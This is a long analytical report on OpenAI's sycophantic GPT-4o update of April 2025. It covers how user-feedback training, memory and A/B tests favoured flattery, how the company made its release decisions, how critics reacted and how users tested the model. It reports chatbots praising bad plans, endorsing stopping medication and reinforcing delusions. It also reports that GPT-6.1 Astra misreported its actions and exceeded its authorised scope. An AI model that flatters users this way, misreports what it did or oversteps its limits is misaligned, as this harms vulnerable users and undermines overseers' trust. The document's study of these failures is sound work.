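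This experiment shows that users' reactions can change a deployed model's personality even when given modest weight. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy because Han and colleagues mainly measured tone, and a cheerful answer can still be honest. Meta's model also ended conversations too soon, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's April update seemed too eager to keep them going. This may be because people click hearts and thumbs at different moments, or because something other than the thumbs signal made ChatGPT so talkative.

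Han and colleagues had a commercial reason to choose hearts. Among new users, those whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in their second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. These are correlations, and people who already like a product tend to rate it generously and come back. But if users reward flattery with hearts and thumbs-ups, a company that relies on these figures will see no sign that it is driving customers away.

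Rewards other than user ratings can also encourage sycophancy. Companies have language models judge answers against written criteria, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant criteria could have this effect. They selected 20 values they thought likely to cause problems, including supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write criteria for each. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The team trained one small Llama model to promote each value and another to suppress it. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress them. The gap had widened from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. Randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

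A three-point difference is far too small to explain the flattery in the April update. But OpenAI had designed ChatGPT's default personality to be "supportive", and admitted in its first postmortem that such qualities can have unintended side effects. OpenAI's other reward signals may therefore have encouraged some flattery too.

### The role of memory

ChatGPT can save facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. *Recalling Too Well*, a 2026 paper, describes how such systems generally extract short notes from a conversation, retrieve the relevant ones later, and add them to the text that the model reads. Memory can thus change an answer without changing the model's weights, although training can affect how the model uses the notes.

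Memory gives a model more material for flattery. When ChatGPT ranked one user among the most interesting people alive, it cited their interest in Japanese kitchen knives as evidence. The model may have taken this detail from a saved memory. If so, differences in memory could help explain why a reporter who asked the same question got a cooler answer. Praise that mentions a real interest sounds more considered than "Great question!", so people may find it harder to recognise as flattery.

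OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Later experiments give more reason to suspect memory. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested how five models gave personal advice with and without information from those conversations. Adding a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

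Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a more consistent effect with invented users. They tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, on messages that invited unwarranted agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by an average of seven percentage points. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model behind the April update. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. The effect also shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

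These profiles were complete and placed where they had the most influence, whereas real memories can be patchy. Memory also can't explain the April update by itself, because ChatGPT had it long before, and OpenAI's release notes mention an improvement to GPT-4o's use of memory in September 2024. The update may have changed how the model used what it remembered, or memory may have made an already flattering model more persuasive for some people.

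### What outsiders cannot check

Studies by Anthropic and Meta show that human ratings can reward agreement and that training on users' reactions can change a chatbot's personality. The claim that this happened in April 2025 rests on statements from OpenAI and on the employees who spoke to the New York Times. OpenAI has not published how much weight it gave each training signal before and after the update, so nobody outside the company can calculate how close the mix was to a tipping point.

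OpenAI also has not published any ablations, which are experiments that retrain a model with one ingredient left out. If removing the thumbs signal stopped the flattery but removing the memory changes did not, the thumbs signal would be the likely cause. Ablations could also implicate more than one change, as in the café example with two harmful changes, where removing either one restores the candid answer. To fully separate the effects of user feedback, memory and fresher data, OpenAI would need to train eight models, one for each combination of the three.

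With access to the April update, outside researchers could have done some of this work, such as measuring how much it flattered people with memory switched off or under different system prompts. But OpenAI released the update only in ChatGPT, as Neowin reported at the time, and not through the API, the service that lets developers run its models directly. The March version, which OpenAI restored, was available through the API, so researchers could run controlled tests on it. For the April update, they have little more than users' screenshots.

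## Why did OpenAI release the update when some of its testers had doubts?

Some OpenAI staff who tested the April update before release disliked it. The company released it anyway because the users who tried it had liked it and the only evidence against it was the impressions of a few employees.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. They kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety and gave those to some users in A/B tests, where HH, the version that became the update, did best. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought something was wrong with it.

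### What each check found

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
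| Hands-on testing | The judgement of experienced model designers | Some thought it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | Nothing, because the release process had no such test | None |

According to OpenAI, the safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user. Someone who wants praise for a bad plan isn't malicious, but giving them that praise can harm them. OpenAI did test answers about suicide and health, but it has not explained why those tests failed to reveal that the model would congratulate a user for stopping their medication. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a release.

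OpenAI and the New York Times differ on how clearly the testers warned the company. In its postmortem of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing because some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. In the Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a much more specific complaint. A member of the Model Behavior team told them that HH felt off, and they report that the model was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

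OpenAI's postmortem and the employees' account could both be accurate if the team named the problem internally but passed only a vague concern to the decision-makers. If the decision-makers had seen the Slack channel, the postmortem understates what they knew. Neither source is neutral, because OpenAI had a reason to present the fault as hard to spot, and the employees spoke months later, when having doubted the update made them look good.

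OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so nobody had a measurement to weigh against the A/B result. The company had already forbidden the behaviour in its Model Spec because it "erodes trust", a line Fortune quoted during the rollback. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as mirroring (copying the user's manner) and emotional reliance, but the company had not made that work part of its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had started building sycophancy tests, and that some AI experts were astounded to learn it did not already have one. Its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

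A basic test would not have been difficult to build. Staff could have tested the March and April versions on the same few hundred bad business plans, false claims and requests for approval, then counted how often each model went along with the user. Anthropic's test alone might not have been enough, since a model can stop echoing users' opinions and still praise a bad business idea.

### What the A/B test could detect

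OpenAI had trained the April update partly on thumbs ratings, and it had apparently been training GPT-4o for much longer on users' choices between side-by-side answers. Its A/B tests count both. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that a shift towards user feedback helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to the full text, which Low (2025) republished in the blog post *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on what they preferred. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

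The A/B test therefore measured the same approval that OpenAI had trained the model to win. A model could do well in such a test by becoming more useful or more flattering. If the woman with the Monday-only café had been in the test group, OpenAI would have counted her thumbs-up for "Trust your instincts" as a sign of improvement. Choosing from several candidates makes this worse, because if they are about equally capable, the one that flatters most has an advantage.

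OpenAI had already seen that users could prefer a model that wasn't much more capable. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, according to people quoted in the article Low reposted. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public voting site. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

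An average can also hide a group of unhappy users. In a hypothetical test, users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the old version's rated answers. With the new version, the rate rises to 66% among four fifths of users and falls to 50% among the rest. The overall rate is 62.8%, so the new version scores higher even though a fifth of users like it much less. OpenAI said it looked at "aggregate metrics", and later admitted its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

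Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users who had HH were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. OpenAI is not known to have used return visits as a reward signal, so this finding is a partly independent check on the ratings. It is also the only known measurement of how the April update changed users' behavior. OpenAI monitored usage for two days after the release but has published no figures from that period.

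The A/B result is known only from employees' descriptions. OpenAI has not said how many people took part, how long the test lasted or how much more often they returned. Some may have come back because the update was better at science or coding. The test also probably compared the update with the March version, which had already drawn complaints about flattery, so it would show the effect of making an already flattering model more flattering.

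The Journal reported that training on user feedback "significantly boosted engagement" on the internal dashboards that tracked daily users, and one person who had worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump". Those remarks concern GPT-4o and its training method in general. They make the employees' account of the A/B test more believable, but they don't show how much of the increase, if any, came from the April update.

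The A/B test may also have missed a reaction that could only appear after a full release. Such tests rely on one person's experience not depending on how many others have the same version, which may not hold for flattery. When only a small number of people had HH, each could take its compliments as a judgment of their own work. Once everyone had it, they could see on X that ChatGPT was calling other people brilliant too. The return-visit result is therefore good evidence that people didn't avoid the model's flattery when they met it privately, but weaker evidence of how they behaved after it became a public joke.

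### The case for trusting the numbers

OpenAI had sensible reasons to trust its A/B test over its testers. A large trial can measure differences too small for any individual to notice. If 100,000 people try each version and about half return the next day, chance alone will rarely produce a gap in return rates of more than half a percentage point. A handful of testers is far less reliable. If five testers each have a one-in-five chance of disliking a good update, at least two of them will object about a quarter of the time, so a company that let two objections stop a release would cancel many good updates.

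The testers were also unlike most users. They knew the Model Spec well and judged ChatGPT's tone for a living, whereas most people wanted help with tasks such as writing an email. A tone that seemed effusive to the testers might have seemed friendly to others. OpenAI could also reverse an update within days, as it soon did, so a mistake need not last long.

There was also a historical reason. Turley had introduced systematic tracking of ChatGPT's use in early 2023, when some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used it. Before that, OpenAI had largely judged success by whether researchers' demonstrations impressed people. Counting users was a way to stop experts from building products mainly for one another. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to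 come back to".

A large sample reduces only random error. If flattery raises a model's ratings, testing the model on ten times as many people measures the raised ratings more precisely but doesn't correct for the flattery. Return visits have a similar weakness, because people go back to things they enjoy as well as things that help them. The testers had reportedly complained that HH was too eager to continue conversations, which could increase use.

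The A/B test showed that users liked HH, and the hands-on testing suggested a reason to worry about why they liked it, so the two results did not really conflict. OpenAI described its choice as whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It could also have delayed the release for a few days to measure the sycophancy. If the New York Times account is right, the testers' complaint was specific enough to check.

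OpenAI accepted most of this criticism in its second postmortem and called the release "the wrong call". It wrote that user feedback is critical but that the company is responsible for interpreting it correctly. It also said that the testers had been sensing a problem that its other measurements missed. OpenAI's mistake was to treat users' approval in the A/B test as sufficient evidence that the model was good for them. It did not conclude that the test had been wrong about what users liked.

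### What OpenAI promised to change

On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, test for sycophancy before releases, and give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, let volunteers try an "alpha" version first in some cases, and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It later declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and devoted more staff and money to the problem, according to the article Low reposted.

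OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy with its next major model. In August 2025, it claimed significant advances in "minimizing sycophancy" in the GPT-5 system card, its public report on the model's testing. The benchmark-listing site Wizwand has two sets of results. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores on fixed prompts, where GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists changes in the prevalence of sycophancy among free and paying users. The online measurement is the more important advance, because OpenAI could now count sycophantic answers in the same kind of trial that had misled it in April.

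Later system cards make it harder to tell whether the testing continued. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) both discuss mental health and emotional reliance but not sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the tests without publishing the results.

The newer tests cover some of the most serious harms that sycophancy can cause. The mental health test includes conversations in which a user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test checks for answers that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI used simulated users whose messages changed in response to the model's answers, and checked every answer in the conversation, which is a considerable improvement on testing single replies. However, these tests count violations of OpenAI's safety policies, and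 a model that told the café owner to trust her instincts probably wouldn't violate any of those policies.

OpenAI has also changed what it measures in A/B tests. With GPT-5.1, it estimated how often the model gave undesirable answers in sensitive conversations, as well as how much users liked it. It warned that these estimates were imprecise because such answers are extremely rare and the trials are fairly small. For example, if a harmful answer appeared in one conversation in 10,000 and a new model doubled that rate, a trial with 50,000 conversations for each version would produce, on average, five harmful answers from the old model and ten from the new one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly three times in ten. Everyday flattery is much more common, so an A/B test that counts it should detect a change far more easily.

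OpenAI said only that it planned to do alpha testing "in some cases". Before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). This feedback was more detailed than a thumbs-up. But OpenAI did not describe the partners as members of the public who had opted in, and partners testing a model for professional work might not notice how it responds to a lonely person or a bad idea.

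OpenAI's record of announcing updates was poor. In March 2025 Willison (2025) had warned developers that the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT tended to "change without warning". OpenAI has since documented at least some incremental updates in much more detail. After it updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, it published an addendum comparing the new version's safety results with those of the August version. The GPT-5.1 addendum lists areas where the new models did worse. These addenda partly fulfil OpenAI's promise to explain limitations, although it published the October results after people had begun using the update.

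### Whether bad behaviour now stops a release

OpenAI's most important promise was to block future launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B results looked good. Its record of keeping this promise is mixed.

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational than its earlier chat model. On the offline test of emotional reliance, the new model did slightly worse than the 3 October version but better than the August one. Early A/B measurements also suggested a decline, with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it was investigating. A slight decline need not stop a launch, and OpenAI never promised that it would. But emotional reliance is close to the problem that had embarrassed the company in April, and this time OpenAI had measurements to consider before the release.

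OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. The new model did significantly worse than its predecessor on tests for gore and sexual content, but OpenAI released it with a separate safeguard against graphic erotic content. The model also scored lower on emotional reliance, though that decline was not statistically significant.

In December 2025, executives also overruled some employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2. The Journal reports that they wanted more time to improve the model, but not that they had concerns about sycophancy or safety. The decision shows that competition could still outweigh internal doubts, though it didn't clearly break a promise.

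At about the same time, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and cited the top of the LM Arena rankings as an example of where OpenAI should be. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thought OpenAI had mitigated the worst effects of the approach. The company told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review. If those safeguards work, OpenAI can learn from users without releasing another update like April's, but it was again asking its staff to pursue the kind of user approval that had misled it.

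The best evidence that OpenAI kept its promise is that in September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, about a month before the model's planned debut. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested whether it accurately reported its actions.

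GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were serious but fairly mundane. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), described a model that was sometimes dishonest about what it had or had not done, continued with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools when that might be unsafe. However, it was less prone than before to giving up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and getting it to persist.

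OpenAI was also comparing the model with a strong predecessor. In OpenAI's test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authority, GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. OpenAI could therefore lose a clear advantage by releasing a successor that overstepped more often.

This was a change from April 2025, when tests for deception mostly tracked progress and did not stop launches. On 2 May, OpenAI had named deception as a fault that could now block a release. Still, the news reports do not connect the cancellation with that promise, and there were other reasons for caution. By September 2026, as Pearl notes, several unreleased AI models had overstepped their limits during tests, and some had deceived people who did not know they were dealing with an AI.

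The decision was also easier than the one about the April update. OpenAI's evaluations had identified the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody had to choose between good metrics and a tester's unease. Customers would have disliked those faults, since people who let a model act for them want to know what it has done. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back, whereas its A/B test in April 2025 had given it one to go ahead.

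## Who objected, and to what?

Users had seemed to like the April update in OpenAI's A/B test, but nearly everyone who wrote about it in public complained. Many users found the tone annoying. Software specialists asked how the model had passed OpenAI's checks, and several people from the AI industry objected to training chatbots to please people at all. A rollback could satisfy users who disliked the tone, and a good explanation might satisfy the specialists, but neither would address the objection to how companies train chatbots.

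### Irritation, distrust and suspicion

Early news coverage was mostly about annoyance. On 29 April Fortune reported that ChatGPT had embraced "toxic positivity" and that its new personality was "putting people off". BGR's headline, *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*, overstated the case, since nobody had measured how most users felt. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* that one user wrote "Oh God, please stop this" after ChatGPT told them they had said something "deep as hell".

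Other users said the flattery made ChatGPT less useful. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) mentions Reddit users who thought so much agreement made the app almost useless. In a post that VentureBeat (2025) quoted on 28 April, the popular X user signulll described a sister with no technical background who had noticed the constant validation and was "having a hard time trusting it anymore". This is a second-hand account of one person's reaction, but distrust is a bigger threat to a brand than irritation, because someone who stops believing ChatGPT's praise may stop believing its other answers too.

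In a widely shared post, a Reddit user described a friend who was asking ChatGPT for help with a troubled relationship. The user said ChatGPT had historically been "pretty good at that", but now it confirmed every negative thought and told the friend to break up. The user accused OpenAI of psychological manipulation and urged readers to run AI models on their own computers.

Some people thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT flatter users on purpose. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user called the release "digital snake oil" and argued that the company was training people to trust ChatGPT, depend on it and eventually pay for it. Lambert (2025) wrote in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that a surprising number of respected people he knew in AI believed the change was intentional and that OpenAI had withdrawn it only because of the backlash.

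Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about how language models are trained, disagreed with them. He blamed a simple error in training and testing, and said of the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies that keeping users "isn't remotely on their radar". This is hard to reconcile with the later New York Times report that OpenAI's A/B test had counted how many users came back each day. Both could be true if the people who trained the candidate models ignored retention but the people who chose between them considered it. OpenAI could then have selected a flattering model without anyone planning the flattery.

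### Critics from inside the industry

Emmett Shear, OpenAI's chief executive for about three days in November 2023, called the sycophancy dangerous on Sunday 27 April, before the rollback began. He wrote on X that models had "a mandate to be a people pleaser at all costs". In his view, companies gave them no room to work out privately how to be both honest and polite, so training turned them into "suck-ups". He argued that any company that shaped a model's personality with A/B tests would get the same result, and said it was also happening with Microsoft's Copilot.

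If Shear was right, ChatGPT's users had less reason to leave, since rival chatbots would flatter them too, and the reputational damage would fall on chatbots in general. But his claim that the result was inevitable is too strong. A company can run A/B tests and still refuse to release the winning version, as OpenAI later said it should have done.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts freely downloadable AI models, shared a screenshot of the Reddit post about the friend's relationship and wrote, "We don't talk enough about manipulation risks of AI!" The warning was reasonable, though his company stood to gain if people followed the post's advice to run their own models. VentureBeat similarly suggested that businesses consider models they could host themselves, and ask suppliers for contracts that guaranteed the right to return to an earlier version. It named no company that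 had left OpenAI over the update.

Simon Willison, the developer who had compared the leaked system prompts, wrote to Goldman that the model was like "a digital yes-man available 24/7" and that people might make important life decisions based on advice that was only meant to make them feel good. He later said OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automated tests and A/B results over the staff who had talked with the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that if those testers collectively thought something was wrong, anyone who still wanted to release the model should have to persuade them first. He also wanted a test for every behaviour described in the Model Spec.

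Two former OpenAI employees raised more basic doubts. One of them, Ryan Lowe, thought that using thumbs-up data in training at all was risky, because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, blaming a combination of changes. Giving the ratings less weight would address the problem OpenAI described, but Lowe's concern would remain because the model would still be trained on them.

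Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, was troubled by what the update implied about the company's control over its models. The day before the rollback, he told Goldman it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, published on 8 May, Adler (2025) agreed that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy, but asked what such tests would have shown. He feared that preventing AI misbehaviour might be well beyond what people could currently manage. If OpenAI can't reliably control flattery, it may also struggle to control more dangerous behaviour.

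### When the joke became a safety story

The jokes and the safety warnings began within days of each other. Shear used the word "dangerous" on 27 April, while users were still competing to get GPT-4o to praise the worst business idea. The next day, VentureBeat described a man who had asked about his IQ in a badly misspelled message and a user who claimed to hear radio signals through the walls. By 30 April, SiliconANGLE had used "dangerously" in a headline. That week, Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* called the release "extremely irresponsible" for a product with so many users, some of whom might be having psychotic episodes.

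The software engineer Sean Goedecke wrote that it seemed dangerous for ChatGPT to confirm users' belief that they were always in the right, because many people use it for advice or therapy. He called sycophancy a "dark pattern", a term for a design that steers users into acting against their own interests.

In its second postmortem, on 2 May, OpenAI accepted that the model's sycophancy was a safety matter, writing that it could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. After that, reporters who linked the flattery to mental health were repeating a point the company had made itself.

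Within a few days, Rolling Stone published *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies*, which described people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. Jones (2025) cited it in an essay about misplaced faith in AI that he posted on 5 May and revised on 7 May. Mowshowitz saw the article as a collection of wild anecdotes and wanted to know how often such things happened. He thought the April update had made the problem much worse but had not started it.

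The New York Times (2025) brought the subject to a much larger audience on 13 June with Kashmir Hill's report on people whom ChatGPT had drawn into conspiracy theories and delusions. One was Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had been using ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May he began discussing with it the idea that we live in a computer simulation, according to *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), The Star's reprint of Hill's report. ChatGPT told him that the world had been built to contain him and that he was waking up. It also told him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication.

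Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, took a bleak view of OpenAI's incentives. He told Hill that a person slowly going insane looks to a corporation like "an additional monthly user" (quoted in Longreads, 2025). If so, the users harmed most would appear in OpenAI's figures as some of its most loyal customers.

The objections therefore shifted from tone to safety between 28 April and 13 June, with the turning point in the first week of May. The April complaints were also about a version that lasted only a few days, whereas the June reports were about ChatGPT as people went on using it. Torres's conversations about the simulation began in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi the same month, and that it was soon telling him he was creating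 a new framework for understanding the world.

The April update cannot have caused those two episodes, but it became part of how people explained them. In July 2025 four former US government technologists wrote the brief on sycophancy that Georgetown Law published. Hill's report had prompted them to write it, but they focused on the April update and OpenAI's account of what had gone wrong. They asked, among other things, who had authorised the release and how OpenAI had told users that they had been getting answers that raised safety concerns. A withdrawn update can therefore keep harming a company's reputation if people later see it as an early sign of something worse.

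### Did candour help?

Critics found OpenAI's first postmortem evasive. Willison called it "relatively thin", and Mowshowitz thought it added almost nothing to what people already knew. 9to5Mac said it was "not the most direct explanation for what happened". A user on OpenAI's forum compared it to someone saying "oopsy, you got us".

The same kind of reader liked the second far more. Willison was "delighted" with it and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service crashes, except that the fault was in an AI's personality. Lambert thought OpenAI had handled the response very well, and predicted that people would cite the document as one of the best descriptions of how an AI company decides to release a model. Lowe, who had recently been criticising OpenAI, was glad the company had written it. Adler respected OpenAI for saying plainly that it had run no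 tests for sycophancy.

Mowshowitz welcomed the extra information in OpenAI's document but argued that it showed the company's testing was close to a "five alarm fire". He was stunned that OpenAI had not previously treated faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release. Tangermann read the same document as an admission that the company "simply didn't do its homework".

OpenAI also gave reporters new material on 2 May, when it revealed that some testers had doubts before the release. That day, VentureBeat's *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o* (Franzen, 2025) presented what had seemed an accident as a decision to ignore a warning. Three months later, Georgetown Law's brief quoted OpenAI's admission that it had no "specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy" as evidence against the company.

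OpenAI's candid postmortem probably helped its reputation with a small group of specialists who had wanted technical detail. I found no good evidence that it changed the minds of ordinary users, few of whom are likely to have read a long document about reward signals. OpenAI had also removed the flattery several days before the postmortem appeared, so any recovery in goodwill might have come from the rollback. Nobody appears to have tested the two effects separately, for example by showing the postmortem to some users and a bare notice of the rollback to others, then comparing how much they trusted OpenAI.

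### How Reddit users tested ChatGPT, and what they did next

The best evidence about how users dealt with sycophancy comes from later in 2025. Noshin and colleagues searched r/ChatGPT, a forum with 11.2 million members, for discussions from July to December. They collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from 54,014 users, then read a selection to identify common themes.

Some users tested ChatGPT by feeding it bad ideas, consulting rival chatbots, or asking about subjects they already knew well, such as the quality of their own writing. Others pretended to be a different person, or asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed with the wording. One user complained that ChatGPT would give an answer about dental care or car trouble and then completely reverse it the next time.

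Many users who noticed sycophancy tried to fix it. About 8% of the discussions were about custom prompts or instructions, such as a standing request for ChatGPT to challenge the user's reasoning. Some people learned to word their questions to hide the answer they hoped for. One suggested asking a neutral question about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, rather than mentioning that you felt ill after eating one and asking whether they are an allergen. Others skipped the compliments. One wrote, in the researchers' paraphrase, that their eyes automatically jump to where the actual content starts.

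All of these people were still using ChatGPT. Others switched to a competitor or stopped discussing personal matters with any AI, but Noshin and colleagues do not estimate how many. One user who had tested ChatGPT with weak startup ideas described setting it up to push back, but also reported moving to Grok, a rival chatbot. Another abandoned a project after deciding that their confidence in it had come from flattery. OpenAI may lose little when a user adds an instruction or ignores a compliment, even if that user complains loudly.

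OpenAI's explanation did not reach everyone. Many users believed the company had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, to keep people engaged. One cited the old system prompt's line about matching the user's "vibe" as proof, months after OpenAI said that line was not the cause of the sycophancy.

The study's percentages should be treated with caution. The researchers found discussions by searching for 73 terms, including "flattery" but also broad words such as "letter", "political" and "conversation". Using a standard list of emotional words, they estimated that 9.96% of discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% expressed negative ones. With this method, a complaint that quotes ChatGPT's "Excellent!" can be counted as approval, so the near tie doesn't show that r/ChatGPT was evenly divided. Reddit's users are also younger, more Western and more comfortable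 with technology than the general public, as Noshin and colleagues acknowledge.

### The people who liked it

At least some of the positive comments in the study were sincere. One user who worked in mental health praised GPT-4o for telling people that it took courage to seek support, which the user considered better than empty compliments. Others said ChatGPT's validation had saved their lives. But these comments came after the rollback, and many were probably part of the later dispute over OpenAI's decision to replace GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence of how people felt about the April update.

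Evidence from April itself is thinner. Transformer wrote that "lots of users seemed to like the sycophancy" but gave no figures. Lambert wondered whether the April update might have been a far better assistant for most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate. He had himself switched to Anthropic's Claude the previous summer because of its personality, and OpenAI's recent work on ChatGPT's personality had helped bring him back.

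Mikhail Parakhin, the former Microsoft executive, suggested that chatbots became flattering because users reacted badly to candour. When ChatGPT's memory feature was new, he wrote, the plan was to let people see the profiles it had made of them. Users objected so strongly to descriptions such as "has narcissistic tendencies" that the profiles had to stay hidden, and this led to the "extreme sycophancy" in training, according to The Decoder. OpenAI gave a different explanation for the April update. Users may also have disliked the critical descriptions without wanting flattery.

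Public posts are a poor measure of how many people enjoyed the flattery. Suppose 500,000 users like a new version and 50,000 dislike it. If one in 500 of the annoyed users posts about it, but only one in 50,000 of the satisfied ones does, there will be 100 complaints and ten compliments, even though satisfied users outnumber annoyed ones ten to one. These numbers are invented, but a similar gap is plausible for the April update. People had more reason to post a screenshot of a ridiculous answer than of a pleasant conversation. Users who had enjoyed being called brilliant also had a reason to keep quiet that weekend, because many people on X were laughing at the same compliment.

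## Did OpenAI lose users or public standing?

No published figure shows that OpenAI lost users because of the April update. Visits to ChatGPT and income from its app both rose in the month after the rollback, but these figures are too coarse to reveal a small loss. Pollsters for a large annual survey of corporate reputations in the US asked people about OpenAI a month before the update and not again until early 2026.

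### OpenAI's own counts

OpenAI only occasionally reveals ChatGPT's weekly user count, usually while announcing something else. The first count in the table comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reaches 400M weekly active users, doubles enterprise customer base* (2025) and also covers the company's other products. The second comes from OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025). Turley gave the third in a remark quoted by Willison (2025). Altman gave the fourth in a speech, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). The last comes from OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

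| Date | Weekly users | Average weekly growth since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2025 | Over 400 million | |
| 31 March 2025 | 500 million | 4.1% |
| 4 August 2025 | About 700 million | 1.9% |
| Early October 2025 | Over 800 million | 1.5% |
| 27 February 2026 | Over 900 million | 0.6% |

OpenAI's first postmortem, on 29 April, also gave a figure of 500 million, but this repeated the March count, so the series has no new count from just before or just after the update. Fortune (2025) reported that in mid-April Altman suggested that one in ten people in the world used OpenAI's systems, and that the number had doubled in a few weeks. A tenth of the world is about 800 million people. Altman may have been counting something other than weekly users, but the gap between 500 million and 800 million is far larger than any plausible loss from a few days of sycophantic responses.

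If the April update had permanently driven away 1% of ChatGPT's users, or 5 million people, new users would have replaced them in about four days at the average growth rate between March and August. If ChatGPT still had 500 million users in late April, it must have grown faster after that, by about 2.4% a week, and would have replaced them in three days. Even a 5% loss would have taken less than three weeks to make up. A loss of that size would have delayed ChatGPT from reaching 700 million users from mid-July to early August, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known about the delay.

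A weekly count also treats someone who opens ChatGPT once a week the same as someone who uses it all day. Someone who had stopped trusting ChatGPT would still count as a user if they asked it one question a week.

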